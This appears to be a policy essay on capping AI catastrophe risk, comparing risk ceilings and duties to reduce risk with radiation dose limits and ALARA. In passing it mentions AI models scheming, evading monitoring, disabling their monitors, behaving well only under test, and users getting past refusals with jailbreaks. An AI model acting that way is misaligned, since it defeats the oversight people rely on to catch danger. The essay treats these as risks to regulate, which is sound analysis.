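One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

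Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models train on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

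*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a simple example of how a developer could game such a limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter "Z". The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

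Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal. They consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), because the limit at least involves a definite number. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Capability could then jump if the limit were lifted or someone stole the methods.

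Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures would improve a capability limit, but none of them gives a probability of catastrophe, so they could not show whether a developer was below a risk ceiling.

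### How current estimates compare with a ceiling

Some prominent estimates of AI risk are far above Russell's ceiling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%. Elon Musk has said 20%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said 10%. According to Russell, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give estimates in the same range, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has said 25%.

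These figures are loosely grounded. Russell describes Acemoglu's as a best guess that takes into account the technology, the state of safety research and the likelihood of regulation. It is hard to compare with a ceiling because the guess would change if a government adopted a strict one. The estimates as quoted have no time period. "Catastrophic harm" may include disasters far short of extinction, and the estimates seem to cover all future AI rather than just the systems on sale today.

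Russell's ceiling applies to a single year, so the estimates must be converted to annual risks before they can be compared with it. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 times Russell's looser figure. A 25% risk over one decade is about 2.8% a year, or nearly 3 million times that figure. Russell says current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

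The estimates could therefore be far too high and still exceed Russell's ceiling. It is much less clear whether they would exceed a looser ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year. Pichai's 10% would roughly equal that ceiling if spread over a century, but would be about ten times the ceiling if spread over a decade.

When the American dose limit of 5 rem a year took effect, hardly anyone still exceeded it. But if the estimates of AI risk are even roughly right, the whole industry would exceed a ceiling at Russell's level from the start.

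Such a ceiling would bind at once, but mainly as a ban. Making it ten times looser might change nothing, because no developer could meet the new limit either. A ceiling on individual systems might have no effect until someone built a system more dangerous than today's chatbots, which may each add very little to the total risk even if the total is high.

### Where a developer would stop without a ceiling

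If developers can reduce the risk by spending money, the shielding calculation applies to AI too. In an invented example, a system starts with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each $1 billion spent on safety cuts the risk by a factor of e (about 2.7). With all amounts in billions of dollars, the quantity to minimize is:

total cost = x + L × 0.01 × e^(−x)

Here x is the spending on safety and L is the loss, in billions of dollars, that the decision-maker counts if the catastrophe happens. More spending is worthwhile until the expected loss, L times the remaining risk, falls to $1 billion. The optimal remaining risk is therefore 1 ÷ L.

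| Loss counted | Risk at which spending stops | Safety spending | Effect of a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 | Effect of a ceiling of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (the firm's own loss) | 1 in 500 | $1.6 billion | $0.7 billion more | $7.6 billion more |
| $10 trillion (a loss to society) | 1 in 10,000 | $4.6 billion | None | $4.6 billion more |
| $72,000 trillion (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 72 million | $13.5 billion | None | None |

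A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 binds the firm but not a decision-maker who counts a $10 trillion loss to society, while a ceiling of 1 in a million binds both. Under the stricter ceiling, the decision-maker who counts the loss to society would have to spend another $4.6 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $1 billion. It is unclear whether a British court would call that spending grossly disproportionate.

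The last row uses a value of $9 million per life, the figure from which the NRC derives its value per person-rem. The resulting stopping point is close to Russell's ceiling, even though Russell based his ceiling on nuclear meltdowns rather than costs. Someone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously and values lives as American regulators do would hardly need the ceiling. Whether a given ceiling binds therefore depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts.

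A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have no financial reason to consider most of the harm to others. The opposite often happens in radiation protection, where many American operators spend more to avoid a person-rem than preventing its health effects is worth to society.

Governments could narrow this gap by making developers pay for more of the risk. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should have insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it has done for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. A price estimate alone would not make developers pay. But if compulsory insurance led the firm in the example to count $1 trillion in potential losses, it would reduce its risk to exactly 1 in 1,000, and a ceiling at that level would no longer bind.

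The example also assumes that safety is cheap. If each cut in risk by a factor of e cost $20 billion, for instance because it delayed a profitable model, the decision-maker who counts $10 trillion would stop at a risk of 1 in 500. The firm would spend nothing, because even the first cut would cost it more than it gained. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would then bind both.

Nobody knows what these cuts in risk cost, or whether the same sum would keep cutting the risk by the same fraction as it gets smaller. Each added layer of concrete absorbs the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it, however thick the wall already is. But some of the risk from an AI system might come from a flaw that nobody understands, and more spending on known safeguards would not remove it. If that part of the risk were 1 in 2,000, the developer could meet a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, but could meet one of 1 in a million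 only by not building the system.

### Whether anyone could prove a breach

No instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model's behavior matches human intentions), but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months.

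Waiting for evidence from experience would take far too long. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year, because at that level of risk there would still be a 5% chance of going that long without one.

Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. This makes it harder for one biased assessor to determine the answer, but small errors compound. If each of five probabilities is half what it should be, multiplying them gives a risk 32 times too low.

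Whether a company breaches the ceiling can also depend on how it combines its experts' estimates. Suppose three assessors put a risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the ceiling is 1 in 500. The middle estimate is half the ceiling, but the average is about 1 in 270, which exceeds it.

Developers have often avoided having to estimate a probability by showing that a model can't do something dangerous at all. A model that fails an easy biology test is unlikely to guide someone through making a weapon. This argument works only while models fail the tests, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that few tests are still hard enough. Once models pass them all, a developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, and both are harder to prove.

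Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on developers for access. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive access to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a regulator would struggle to defend a finding in court if the evidence had to stay secret.

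Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These arrangements would make it easier to verify compliance with a limit on something measurable, but to check a risk ceiling, the evaluators would still have to turn what they saw into a probability.

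With evidence this weak, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the ceiling. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would rarely bind if a regulator had to prove that a developer's risk exceeded it, because the developer could almost always defend a lower estimate. If the developer had to prove that its risk was below the ceiling, the same limit might stop every frontier developer, including any whose systems were safe.

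Koessler and colleagues would avoid much of this by using a risk ceiling to help set capability thresholds, and then judging models mainly against those thresholds. The ceiling would then work through the thresholds, much as a dose limit works through dose constraints. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, but deciding which capability corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000 still relies on the same uncertain estimates.

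### Dividing a total among developers

Ten developers that each pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 could together pose a risk of about 1 in 100. To keep the industry's total at 1 in 1,000, each would have to stay below about 1 in 10,000. In the example above, a decision-maker who counts a $10 trillion loss would reduce risk to that level even without a ceiling. An eleventh developer would lower each developer's share of the total, and the ceiling would then bind even on that decision-maker.

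This assumes the risks are separate. If all ten systems would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, the total might be little more than 1 in 1,000.

Radiation regulators face a milder version of this problem when they set constraints on separate sources, because most people live near few sources, if any, and the doses rarely add up for one person. An AI catastrophe could reach everyone, so every developer's risk would fall on the same people.

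Equal shares would be simple, but a company could gain a larger allowance by splitting in two, and every new company would reduce everyone else's share. Dividing the total to minimize combined cost would reward the developer that is worse at safety with a larger share. Suppose two developers share a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and cutting risk by a factor of e costs the first $2 billion and the second $1 billion. The combined cost is lowest when their shares are proportional to these costs, so the first may pose a risk of 1 in 1,500 and the second only 1 in 3,000.

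OpenAI's proposal applies the same capability limit to every developer, so it doesn't have to divide a total risk ceiling among them. The total risk could then keep rising as more developers reached the limit.

Many developers instead assess marginal risk, the amount of risk a new system adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes them for using inconsistent baselines, including human performance. If the baseline includes competitors' latest systems, a new model that matches them appears to add no risk. Under a limit of 0.1 percentage points per release, 20 successive releases that each add 0.09 points would all comply, but together they would add 1.8 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' expected systems in the baseline could make every company reckless, because each would assume that the others will be reckless.

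Total risk depends on the time period as well as the number of developers. An industry that posed a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe every year would have nearly a 5% chance of causing one within 50 years.

### Why a ceiling might matter more for AI

There is good reason to expect an AI risk ceiling to constrain companies more than a dose limit does, because an AI developer would bear only part of the losses it caused society. Reactor operators have their own reasons to keep doses low, including a shortage of welders and the expense of shutdowns. An AI developer that spends more on safety may protect its reputation, but it also risks losing customers to a faster rival.

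Competition also weakens any requirement that lets a company weigh the benefits of a safety measure against its burdens. A developer could argue that another month of testing was unreasonable because a less careful rival would use the time to overtake it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that similar reasoning about rival countries has already replaced agreed safety goals and lowered safety thresholds. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. A ceiling that applied to every developer, however burdensome, would rule out the argument about rivals.

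Learning from mistakes is harder too. A health physicist who underestimates the dose from one repair can plan the next one better, and the first crew will probably suffer no detectable harm, but a developer that underestimates the risk of extinction can't try again if extinction happens. Smaller incidents can still provide warnings, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of them in 2026. No risk ceiling required this, which suggests that other pressures have some effect, at least after something has visibly gone wrong.

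Koessler and colleagues add that once companies know how large a risk is, they have strong incentives to decide it is acceptable. A ceiling chosen in advance makes that harder.

### How developers could meet a ceiling on paper

If a ceiling fixes how much risk is acceptable, companies have more reason to dispute how large the risk is. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling would encourage artificially low estimates, and that companies could present them as plausible because the process is subjective. Radiation protection has had a milder form of this problem even with measured doses, since the NRC's test for reactors gave plants a reason to inflate their forecasts.

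Many governments would rather accept an optimistic risk estimate, narrow the definition of catastrophe or raise the ceiling than halt a large industry over a disputed number. A government that did enforce its ceiling could constrain only the developers under its authority, and a system built elsewhere could still cause a catastrophe that affected the country's citizens.

The case against a ceiling is strongest when the ceiling is very low, such as 1 in 100 million, because no available evidence could show whether a developer had complied. The case is weaker for a ceiling of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A credible warning sign, such as a model that repeatedly disables its monitoring, might persuade most assessors that a developer had exceeded a ceiling that high, even if they disagreed widely about the exact risk.

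An AI risk ceiling could be worse than none if developers met it only on paper. If a government certified that a system posed a risk below 1 in a million when the true figure was 1 in 100, the public and other developers might rely on the system much more than they should. By contrast, mistaking a radiation dose limit for the boundary between safe and unsafe doses does little harm, because most workers are far below the limit.

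## What a duty to reduce AI risk further would need

A frontier developer that considers its risk acceptable rarely has any duty to reduce it further. Parts of such a duty exist in the EU's code of practice, California's law on frontier AI and developers' own policies. But they lack much of what makes optimization workable in radiation protection, starting with a unit for measuring improvement and a monetary value for it.

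### Where existing rules let a developer stop

Developers can sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each developer to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk and to apply them with a safety margin before releasing a model. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model. Once the risk is acceptable, it may proceed even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing.

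The code's preamble goes a little further and says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art". The detailed commitments apply that standard to testing and risk estimation, but safeguards only have to be "appropriate".

OpenAI's policy has a similar stopping point. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. "Minimized" alone would resemble ICRP's 1954 call for the lowest possible exposure, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier. An internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leaders decide.

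Google DeepMind's framework includes safety cases. These only have to show that a system is "safe enough" in a given setting, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), so they don't by themselves require further risk reduction.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a fixed stopping point, its commitment to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company instead explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks.

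The policy also contains the closest thing to ALARA in any of these documents. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. This commitment applies however low Anthropic's risk already is, but only once a competitor has put the safeguard in place, and the company won't necessarily delay a model to meet it.

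The California Legislature's *SB 53* mostly makes large developers follow their own plans, by requiring them to write, implement and publish a framework for managing risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. But the law does carry civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer whose framework included a duty to keep reducing risk could therefore face a penalty for ignoring it.

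The two companies have little reason to do that. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is likewise separate from its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that may go beyond the law. This separation probably keeps the companies' more ambitious promises out of the documents that California can enforce.

American injury law comes closer to a general duty, because a company can be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable in this way even if they comply with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His position is closer to the Eighth Circuit's approach to radiation injuries than to the Third Circuit's. But courts award damages only after someone has been harmed, and no company could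 pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

The most direct proposal is to import the British duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends using ALARP in safety cases for frontier AI. A developer would document the risk left after each safeguard, and could accept that risk once reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction was worth.

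### One release with four options

In an invented example, a developer has finished a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model refuses requests for such help, but some users get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts called jailbreaks. The developer could spend $20 million and six weeks building a classifier, a second model that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Once running, it would halve the risk.

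The model will be sold until a fixed date 60 weeks away and would earn $100 million a week. If the developer sold it only to vetted customers for the first six weeks, those customers would pose no risk, but the developer would lose 30% of its sales in that time. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion. The table shows the cost of each option plus the remaining expected harm, for three estimates of the risk without a classifier.

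| Option | Cost | Risk left | Total at 1 in 1,000 | Total at 1 in 10,000 | Total at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no classifier | $0 | 100% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Release now, add classifier in six weeks | $20 million | 55% | $5.5 billion | $570 million | $75 million |
| Vetted customers only until classifier is ready | $200 million | 45% | $4.7 billion | $650 million | $245 million |
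| Delay the whole release | $620 million | 45% | $5.1 billion | $1.07 billion | $665 million |

The classifier is worth building at all three levels of risk, and would still be worth building if the risk were only 1 in 200,000. So the developer can decide to build it without a good estimate of the risk.

Selling to vetted customers removes as much risk as delaying the whole release, at a third of the cost, so full delay is never the best choice here. A developer that compared only immediate release and full delay would miss this option, a mistake ICRP warned about.

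The hard decision is whether to restrict sales for the first six weeks. This costs $180 million more than adding the classifier later and removes another tenth of the original risk. It is worth the money only if the original risk is above about 1 in 5,600. If the developer had to keep reducing risk until costs were three times the benefits, as a British court might require, the threshold would be about 1 in 17,000. Assessors could easily disagree about whether the model's risk is above either threshold.

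The cost of the restriction is also uncertain. If customers who can't buy the model buy a competitor's instead, the developer loses $180 million but society loses much less. If only a tenth of the lost sales counted as a cost, the restriction would be worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 56,000. A law would have to specify whether to count the developer's loss or society's.

Competitors can also reduce the benefit of a restriction. If nine out of ten people blocked by the classifier could do the same harm with another company's model, the restriction would remove only a hundredth of the original risk. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, it wouldn't be worth $180 million. Radiation protection doesn't have this problem, because shielding a worker at one plant doesn't expose workers at another.

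Anthropic made a decision of this kind in 2026, though about training rather than release. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No security incident forced the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

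Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His reason concerns the competitive disadvantage of waiting. To judge whether six weeks was too long or too short, an outsider would also need an estimate of how much risk the delay removed.

### Measuring and pricing a reduction in risk

A health physicist can measure the dose rate before and after installing a shield, and an AI developer can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. But the risk of catastrophe may have fallen by much less than a factor of ten, because the remaining cases could be the most dangerous, or the model could have learned to behave well only in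 tests.

Such measurements can still help a developer decide what to do first. If one classifier blocks 90% of known jailbreaks for $5 million and another blocks 50% for $50 million, the first is the better purchase. The developer can rank the two without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but needs that probability to decide when further spending is no longer worthwhile.

The EU's code requires developers to compare the risk a model poses with its safeguards in place to the risk it poses when testers draw out its full capabilities. This comparison shows the safeguards' combined effect, but a developer optimizing them needs to know how much each one adds to the others, which can be much less than it achieves alone. Two classifiers that each block 90% of jailbreaks would together let through 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 10% if the same prompts fooled both.

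Safeguards can also create new risks. Feakins and colleagues note that training a model on human ratings can make it flatter its users, so a developer that uses this training to prevent dangerous answers may have to accept more flattery. Similarly, a respirator that slows a job can increase a worker's exposure to external radiation.

Developers often describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Using these phrases may be more honest than making up a percentage, but they are too imprecise to measure what a new safeguard achieved, since one that halved the risk might leave every phrase unchanged.

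A price on risk is easier to supply, because a government could set one. At the $9 million per life the NRC uses, an attack that killed a million people would count as a $9 trillion loss, close to the figure in the example. People would disagree about the number, but they also disagreed about the value of a person-rem, and the NRC adopted one anyway.

Extinction is harder to price. Feakins and colleagues observe that its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would produce an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem by letting a developer stop reducing risk once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. A regulator would first have to choose a finite value, such as $72,000 trillion for 8 billion lives, or tell developers to judge extreme risks without this calculation.

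### Planning values and records of rejected options

The safety margin in the EU's code works somewhat like a dose constraint. It has to allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do, for improvements made after the assessment, and for users who get around the safeguards. But the code does not set the size of the margin, and each developer chooses the criteria to which it applies.

With a numerical ceiling, a planning value would be simple to set. A developer limited to a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year might allow 1 in 5,000 for each new model, which would leave room for five models. Proving that a model met that value would be as hard as proving that the developer met the ceiling.

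Goals for particular safeguards are easier to check. Anthropic publishes goals with target dates and grades itself on them, much as some plants set yearly ALARA goals. One goal was to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system.

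The early finish could mean that the team did well or that the goal was too easy, as with a job that ends far below its forecast dose. Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success, which is some evidence that the goal was not too easy. After meeting the goal, Anthropic took it off its list. Under a duty to keep reducing risk, it would have to consider whether a harder goal was worth the cost.

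Keeping a record of rejected options needs no new science. Under the EU's code, a developer describes every safeguard it has adopted and the limitations of each, but doesn't have to list those it considered and rejected. In the example, the regulator would learn about the classifier but might never hear that the developer could have sold only to vetted customers for six weeks.

The EU could fix this by requiring developers to add a table to their reports listing each safeguard they rejected, its expected effect, its cost and the reason for rejecting it. Developers would have to submit the table confidentially, since a list of missing safeguards would help attackers. The code already gives the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, access to reports that developers can redact in any public version.

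The table would change developers' behavior only if someone read it and could object. Employers' records are useful to British prosecutors because employers bear the burden of proof. If an AI regulator bore that burden instead, it would have to use the developer's table to show that a rejected safeguard was worth its cost.

### Comparing developers and judging their decisions

Amodei believes that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. INPO's rankings put similar pressure on nuclear plant managers.

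Nuclear plants can make such comparisons more easily than AI developers because they share a common unit, collective dose, and lose little by telling each other how they reduced it. AI developers might reveal valuable research by explaining a safeguard in detail, and there are few of them to compare. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its requirements.

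A ranking also can't show whether the best company is good enough. Amodei wants other companies to match Anthropic's standard, which Mowshowitz considers "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, every developer could match that standard and still pose far too much risk.

Someone still has to judge whether a developer's decision was reasonable. Anthropic's policy sometimes requires outside experts to review its risk reports, including when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers can see almost everything and publish their comments, which must include recommendations for reducing risk further. This resembles a WANO review of a nuclear plant, and in both cases the company can decline the advice.

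If reviewers recommend a safeguard and it is still missing a year later, they could at least ask why. But reviews may not happen often enough for that, and most of the evidence still comes from the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organization GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they rely on self-reporting.

Most proposals for government inspectors would have them check whether a developer meets a set standard, which is easier than judging whether it should reduce risk further. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a LessWrong post, recommends a defined standard, an independent audit before release, incident reports afterward and a regulator with power to block a release that falls short. An auditor could check whether a classifier blocks a required share of jailbreaks without deciding whether a better one would be worth six weeks. In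 July 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight and independent evaluation, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Judging what is reasonable requires people who know what a safeguard costs and how well it works elsewhere. The drafting experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with better pay and faster hiring. A hundred good engineers could probably compare the safeguards of 15 companies fairly well. They would have more trouble with a disputed estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but some decisions, such as the one about the classifier, don't depend on that estimate.

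If inspectors lacked that expertise, they could instead check whether each developer had followed its own plan, as SB 53 in effect allows. That would give developers a reason to promise little, as the NRC's old test gave reactor operators a reason to inflate their forecasts.

### When rivals decide what is reasonable

Competition may be the biggest threat to a duty based on what is reasonable. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it might "adjust" its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from hard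 commitments would upset some people. He added that the policy had always allowed for changes if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

Rivals' behavior sometimes changes which precautions are worth taking. The EU's code excuses a developer from securing a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. Thieves would gain little from stealing it, so guarding it would waste money. But a developer can use the same reasoning to avoid securing a model that is slightly better than its competitors', and the competitors can use it in return.

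GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a strong duty is unlikely to come from individual companies.

A law could deal with part of the problem by letting a developer count as costs the engineers' time and the benefits users would lose during a delay, but not sales that went to a competitor. In the example, restricting the release could then be reasonable at a tenth of the risk. The developer would still lose the sales, so it would oppose such a law unless its competitors had to meet the same standard.

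Regulators could also treat good practice as a minimum. Once one developer had shown that a classifier worked at a reasonable cost, the others would have to adopt a similar one or show that theirs was as good. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards is a voluntary version of this rule. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the EU's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

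This would make competition somewhat useful, because a company that developed a cheap safeguard could impose its cost on rivals. But a company that expected to be held to its own best work might avoid trying expensive safeguards. Good practice is also a low standard in a young industry. Feakins and colleagues point out that carmakers and energy companies can take their safety requirements from established standards, while frontier AI developers mostly can't.

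### Endless cost and paperwork

The NRC complained that ALARA lacked a reasonable stopping point, and that problem could be worse for AI. The harm from a radiation worker's dose is limited, so adding more shielding soon brings little benefit. But if extinction is valued at $72,000 trillion, halving even a 1 in 100,000 risk of it would be worth $360 billion. A regulator who took that figure literally could demand years of delay because of a probability that nobody can measure.

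One remedy is to specify in advance when a developer may stop looking for further safeguards, as British nuclear regulators do by defining a level of risk that is broadly acceptable. An AI regulator would have to base the stopping point on something easier to observe than a probability. It could exempt models that cannot pass even basic tests of dangerous capabilities, or let developers reject any safeguard that had shown no benefit in a fair trial.

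For now, developers seem more likely to spend too little on safety than too much, because they bear only part of the harm they might cause. Paperwork is a more immediate concern than overspending. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision the company has already made. To prevent this, they would start the safety case at the beginning of development. They argue that engineers make an aircraft engine safe through many design decisions, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence.

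Their remedy would help with the release example. A developer that had considered the classifier before training the model could have had it ready at release without losing sales. The six-week delay is expensive mainly because the developer thought of the safeguard late. An inspector who looked only at the release decision might conclude that waiting was unreasonable and miss the developer's unreasonable decision, a year earlier, to train the model without considering the classifier.

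### Complying at a high level of risk

A developer could satisfy a duty to reduce risk and still release a very dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, and the only remaining safeguard would halve that chance for $400 billion. The safeguard would avoid an expected loss of $100 billion, so its cost is four times its benefit. If a cost is grossly disproportionate once it reaches three times the benefit, the developer may release the model without the safeguard and truthfully say that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

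Anthropic's present policy could allow something similar. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It may still go ahead if it believes that the benefits are large enough, or that its own contribution to the risk is small given other developers' systems. If the second argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report, but this requirement doesn't cap the risk.

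For radiation, ICRP recommends applying the limit first. Under a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the developer in this example would have to find another safeguard or keep the model off the market, whatever the cost.

The two requirements would also fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to have both. A ceiling depends on an estimate of the total risk, while a duty can sometimes be applied with much less information. A regulator can see that a developer should buy a $20 million classifier without knowing whether the model's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In radiation protection, the limit is easier to enforce than the duty, because an inspector can read a dose from a badge but has to argue about what was reasonable. For AI developers, a duty to take clearly worthwhile precautions might be easier to enforce than a ceiling, at least until assessors can estimate risk better.

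That advantage disappears for expensive precautions. When a safeguard means giving up a profitable model altogether, the developer and the regulator are back to disputing the probability, and a duty that allows for cost also lets the developer argue that the safeguard is too expensive.

### When the duty becomes a reason for a loose ceiling

Relying on the duty to make up for a weak ceiling is risky, as American radiation protection shows. In 2012 the NRC left its limit at 5 rem despite a higher estimate of the cancer risk, partly because ALARA also applied. The agency now proposes to keep that limit and drop ALARA.

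The same could happen with AI. A government might set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 because no developer could meet a lower one, and also require developers to reduce risk further where reasonable. If developers then reported risks of about 1 in 20,000, a stricter ceiling would seem unnecessary. New evidence might later show that catastrophes were ten times as likely as assessors had thought, putting the true risk at about 1 in 2,000. Developers would still be under the ceiling, so there would be little pressure to lower it. If a later government then repealed the duty to reduce risk further as vague and expensive, developers could lawfully let the risk double.

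Regular reviews would make this less likely. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter recommended revising the code about every two years. A law could require a regulator to reconsider the ceiling whenever risk estimates changed substantially. The law could also require the ceiling to fall if the duty is repealed.

Automatically lowering the ceiling to the level the best developers had achieved would be riskier. Each improvement would bring a stricter rule, giving developers a reason to stop improving or to underreport their progress. A regulator could weaken that incentive by giving several years' notice, but the industry considers a six-week delay very substantial, so a ceiling set years ahead might apply to systems nobody had anticipated.
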